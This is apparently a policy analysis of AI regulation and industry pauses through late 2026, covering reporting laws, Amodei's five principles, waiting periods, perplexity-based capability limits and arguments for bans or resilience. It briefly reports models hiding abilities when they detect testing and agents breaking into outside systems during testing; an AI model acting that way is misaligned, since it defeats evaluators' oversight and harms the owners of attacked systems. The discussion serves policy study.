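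A joint trigger could still fail to go off if a model detected that it was being tested and hid an ability that would put it over the threshold. If regulators set the threshold very low to allow for this, they will halt many harmless systems, and developers may stop taking the alarm seriously. Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that she was fairly unconcerned about fire by the last one.

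Regulators could also use incidents as triggers. For example, if any company's agents used a type of test to break into an outside system, a rule could require every leading developer to suspend that type of test immediately, until investigators had found the cause. Such a rule would not depend on evaluations detecting a model's abilities. But it would work only for failures that people can detect and survive, and companies would need a strong reason to report their own.

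## Is the response to AI risk timely and sufficient?

Companies and governments have responded to catastrophic AI risk in several ways, but people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether the response is enough. The dispute grew in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow development, and again on 30 November, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, within hours of each other, published separate proposals for limiting their own industry.

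### The record since March 2023

The table includes appeals as well as rules, because several of the best-known steps were requests that bound nobody.

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter for a six-month pause | March 2023 | Nobody | – | Asked developers to slow capability |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, voluntarily | From 2025 | Could halt a model, but each company judges its own |
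| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2024 | Companies offering models in the EU | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Mainly adds risk assessment and reporting |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Large developers | January 2026 | Adds reporting |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Nobody | – | Asked for a ban |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Large developers | January 2027 | Adds reporting |
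| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Nobody | – | Asked for tools to slow capability |
| OpenAI's first pause | August 2026 | OpenAI | At once, for two weeks | Slowed part of its training |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 2026 | OpenAI | At once | Stopped training and testing of its most capable models |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | On signing | Adds internal controls and outside audits |
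| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 2026 | Anthropic | Until January 2027 at the earliest | Slows its next model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | November 2026 | Anthropic | From its next frontier model | Slows the use of new models in research |

Legally binding measures mostly require companies to describe their risks. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois has also passed an AI law. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

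The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and make them withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. But these powers apply only to models on sale in Europe, so they would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model in the United States.

How well reporting rules work also depends on how seriously companies take them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game.

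Only the company pauses slowed the development of more capable AI, and each company could end its pause at any time. The pauses did not stop the industry as a whole. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap is a fair measure of how much the delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but not of how much it improves safety. At the rate Gan calculates for a pause at the start, six weeks would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 71%.

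### Effective dates and forecast dates

All the laws in the table will be in force by January 2027. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030, and the median date in the 2023 survey for machines that can do every task is 2047, so the laws are timely if judged by date alone. They are probably not sufficient, because a company can comply with all of them and still build a system it cannot control.

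A stronger law would have to be agreed and implemented in turn. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could advance when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. If Congress took a year to pass a law and officials took another year to set up an agency to enforce it, enforcement would begin in January 2029. If Congress could not overcome a veto and had to start again under the next president, enforcement would begin in January 2031.

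The first date is early enough for a 2030 deadline, but the second is too late. If the deadline is instead based on the 2023 survey, the chance of being late is only about 12% for the first date and 16% for the second, assuming the same even spread of probability as before.

Both dates are too late for the internet takeover that Amodei warned in September might become possible between March and September 2027. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a disaster but not necessarily a point of no return. If he is right, voluntary measures will have to protect people until a law takes effect. He had already complained about the slowness of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

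### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a more capable swarm of badly behaved agents might do.

He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults, and he believes an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

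This applies Ord's point about nearsightedness to a whole industry, and it is reasonable for technical research. But much of the response can be developed without a dangerous model to study. Governments could have spent the years since 2023 developing ways to count chips and inspect data centres, which would now let them slow development if they chose to.

The September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, similar to the access some bank supervisors have inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

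### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this plan into principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
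2. Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. Officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model whose risks were unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
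5. Officials could stop companies from training or deploying a model above a given level of capability if its safeguards did not match that level.

The second and fifth principles would go well beyond any law in the table, because officials could stop a model before it was finished. UA.News reports that, for the fifth, Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies devote to new capabilities, but he prefers capability thresholds set by an agency. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every rule.

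Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and will delay it further if safety and security have not improved enough. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

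Inspectors may see less than was promised in the third principle. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### What a waiting period delays

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Anthropic's wait is 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

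Researchers can still use the old model while they wait. If the new model would make their work s times as fast, a wait of w days delays its successor by

w × (1 − 1/s) days,

provided the successor takes longer than w days to build.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 12.5 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 37.5 days |
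| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 67.5 days |

A waiting period therefore causes little delay while progress is gradual and the most delay when a new model would greatly speed up research. This is useful because Amodei fears a sudden speed-up. At present, the 14-day wait probably delays each successor by less than a week. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it, and a single new model presumably adds less than that.

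Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's voluntary offer to wait 14 days per model generation almost too feeble for words. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. The voluntary waits would then add at most 84 days, which is less than the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of that range and so might be enough.

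### Perplexity as a speedometer

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for coordinated limits, though Mink observed in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he gave few specifics. Any limit on capability requires a way to measure it, and on 22 November Pachocki proposed one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text.

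A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity on a test text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 once and 1/8 the next time, the average is about 1.39, and raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

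The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists abilities that appeared as OpenAI's scores fell. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
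| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in pretraining, faster than researchers can improve monitoring. Under his proposal, companies would therefore agree on a score that none would go below until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He has not proposed a first limit or a date.

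### Where the measure fails

Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, acknowledges four weaknesses of the score. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The way a company divides text into tokens can change a model's score even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the model's total uncertainty over a passage is 100 units, the score is 1.0 when the passage contains 100 tokens and 1.25 when it contains 80. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

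It is hard to tell how large an improvement is because the minimum possible error is unknown. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.76 to 0.70. That removes 23% of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.50, but 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to correspond to large gains in intelligence. If he is right, equal reductions in error would become more dangerous as models approach the minimum.

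The most serious problem with perplexity as a measure is that it misses gains from later training. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between those models came from training after the first stage and from models that reason at length. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

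Outside researchers disagree about how much these faults matter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, while Microsoft's AI chief objects that companies' scores are not comparable. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural basis for limits. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, considers it better than counting computing power, because companies now make much of their progress by using the same computing power more efficiently, which a limit on the score would take into account.

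Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Companies could therefore measure exactly how close they were to a limit without knowing whether the limit itself was safe. This makes perplexity more useful for checking whether everyone has slowed down than for deciding when they must.

### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even though it describes building smarter AI as imperative. They argue that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, even if developers had given it exactly the right goals. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as saying that society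 will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models, and perplexity would be the main measure of capability, alongside other evaluations.

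OpenAI's proposal goes further than Amodei's plan in one way, because it would restrict how capable even a well-behaved AI could become. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei gives those powers to government agencies. Until OpenAI answers these questions, its proposal cannot be timely or sufficient, because there is nothing yet to put into effect.

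### Ban superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think slowing down is far too little. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot precisely choose the systems' goals. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by learning from failures, they say, but a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Methods tested only on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a much stronger one.

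Some advocates want an international ban strict enough that nobody could keep more than about eight of the best 2024 AI chips without monitoring. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is more moderate, calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

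The case for a ban is strongest if the catastrophe is irreversible and nobody knows which system will cause it. Häggström compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that driving more slowly only delays the fall, so the driver has to stop. This argument depends on the road leading over the edge and the fog not lifting. If research during a slowdown can show where the danger is, developers may have time to avoid it.

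Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. A pause that covered every country would remove Amodei's first objection, but he does not make clear whether he would support one.

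The main problem with a ban is how long it would take to put in place. Rival governments would have to agree on it, and agreement was the slowest stage of the response to climate change. If they need ten years and the deadline is 2030, a ban is sufficient but not timely. Its supporters can fairly answer that any serious international slowdown needs most of the same inspections. They can also say that governments could lift the ban if the danger turned out to be small, though people would have missed years of medical progress by then.

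### Build the means to slow down now

*Pacing the Frontier* calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research, but it does not call for a slowdown. Its signatories include some of the people who set the pace of AI development, among them Amodei and Pachocki, as well as Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, a signatory who leads research at the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would do.

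The economic argument for this position is good. In the earlier worked example, preparing first and deciding later cost less than taking full action immediately or waiting. People who think the danger is small can also support it, because preparing the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them.

But the plan works only if the deadline is at least a few years away. Estimates for preparing Plan A's inspections range from one to two years, so if work had begun in July 2026, the tools would have been ready between July 2027 and July 2028. That leaves ample time if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and governments agree quickly, but little or none if Pachocki's avalanche begins in 2027. Someone must also decide to use the tools, and governments have not yet agreed on a threshold or a procedure.

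### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that strong restrictions are premature. They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory and how widely people use it. Hospitals, banks and governments adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. That would give people time to notice problems and correct them with ordinary tools such as audits, access controls and shutdown procedures.

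They also think restrictions could make society less safe. Limiting AI to a few approved companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Enforcement becomes harder as the cost of building capable systems falls. Better network security, disease surveillance and protection for whistleblowers would help against whatever danger appeared, including from people who ignored the rules. In the terms of the worked example, Narayanan and Kapoor believe q is high, because the deadline is distant and most failures are recoverable.

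The break-ins of 2026 are evidence for both sides. They support the argument for resilience because Hugging Face detected the attack and recovered, and Amodei himself says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to use them.

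Building resilience also takes time. Anthropic, which has some of the best tools for finding faults in software, still had more than 18,000 security problems to fix. A water company or a small hospital would need much longer. If attackers improve within months, defences that take years to build are no more timely than a slow treaty. Better defences are worth building on almost any view, but they can replace restrictions only if every early failure is reversible.

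### Losing the race and protecting the leaders

The Trump administration has refused to slow AI down and has treated it mainly as a contest with China. Amodei's own estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones gives this position some support. If every 60- to 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-month lead would last for two to three generations of models, and a 12-month lead for four to six.

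This position assumes that a country that falls behind cannot catch up. If a rival's lead in AI would be permanent, a government should accept a considerable risk of accidents to avoid it. If the United States could catch up, a delay of a few months matters much less. The calculation also exaggerates the loss, because a wait delays progress by its full length only when new models speed up research enormously. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and the AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

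Industry critics object instead that AI companies could shape regulation in their own favour. In 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to do so. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that the leading companies can afford many lawyers and would write rules that keep new rivals out. He adds that Amodei worries at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could switch it off. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

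Anthropic has given these critics some evidence. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November principles address part of the complaint, since they leave states free to go further, preserve liability and apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas this debate is happening openly and much of the public distrusts the industry.

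A company can also profit from a justified rule. The charge of self-interest is a reason to check who writes the thresholds and whether new companies can meet them, but it is not evidence about when AI will become dangerous. Le Pogam's objection about officials is harder to answer. A government could use the power to stop training to punish a company or control a technology, and the clear procedures Amodei requires would help only if courts enforced them.

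### A rival's tactic

Chinese officials have seen the American call for a slowdown as a tactic to hold back a competitor. Amodei's essays make that suspicion easy to understand. His third step is to hold talks with China while "holding the line on export controls", and his second essay supports three more bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He has also said that democracies should slow down only as much as their lead allows, which Beijing could interpret as asking China to accept second place.

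The best reply is that the restrictions fall on American companies. Anthropic has delayed its own model, and the proposed waiting period would bind developers under American law but leave Chinese laboratories free to catch up. A government that wanted only to hold China back could tighten export controls without slowing its own industry.

That reply is less reassuring if China cannot check what American companies do in private. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during its delay, and a company could resume full training within days. A Chinese government that had slowed its own developers might therefore find out too late to respond, and American officials have the same fear about China. Inspections in both countries would address this fear, but chip controls alone would not, because they restrict China without letting it verify what American companies do.
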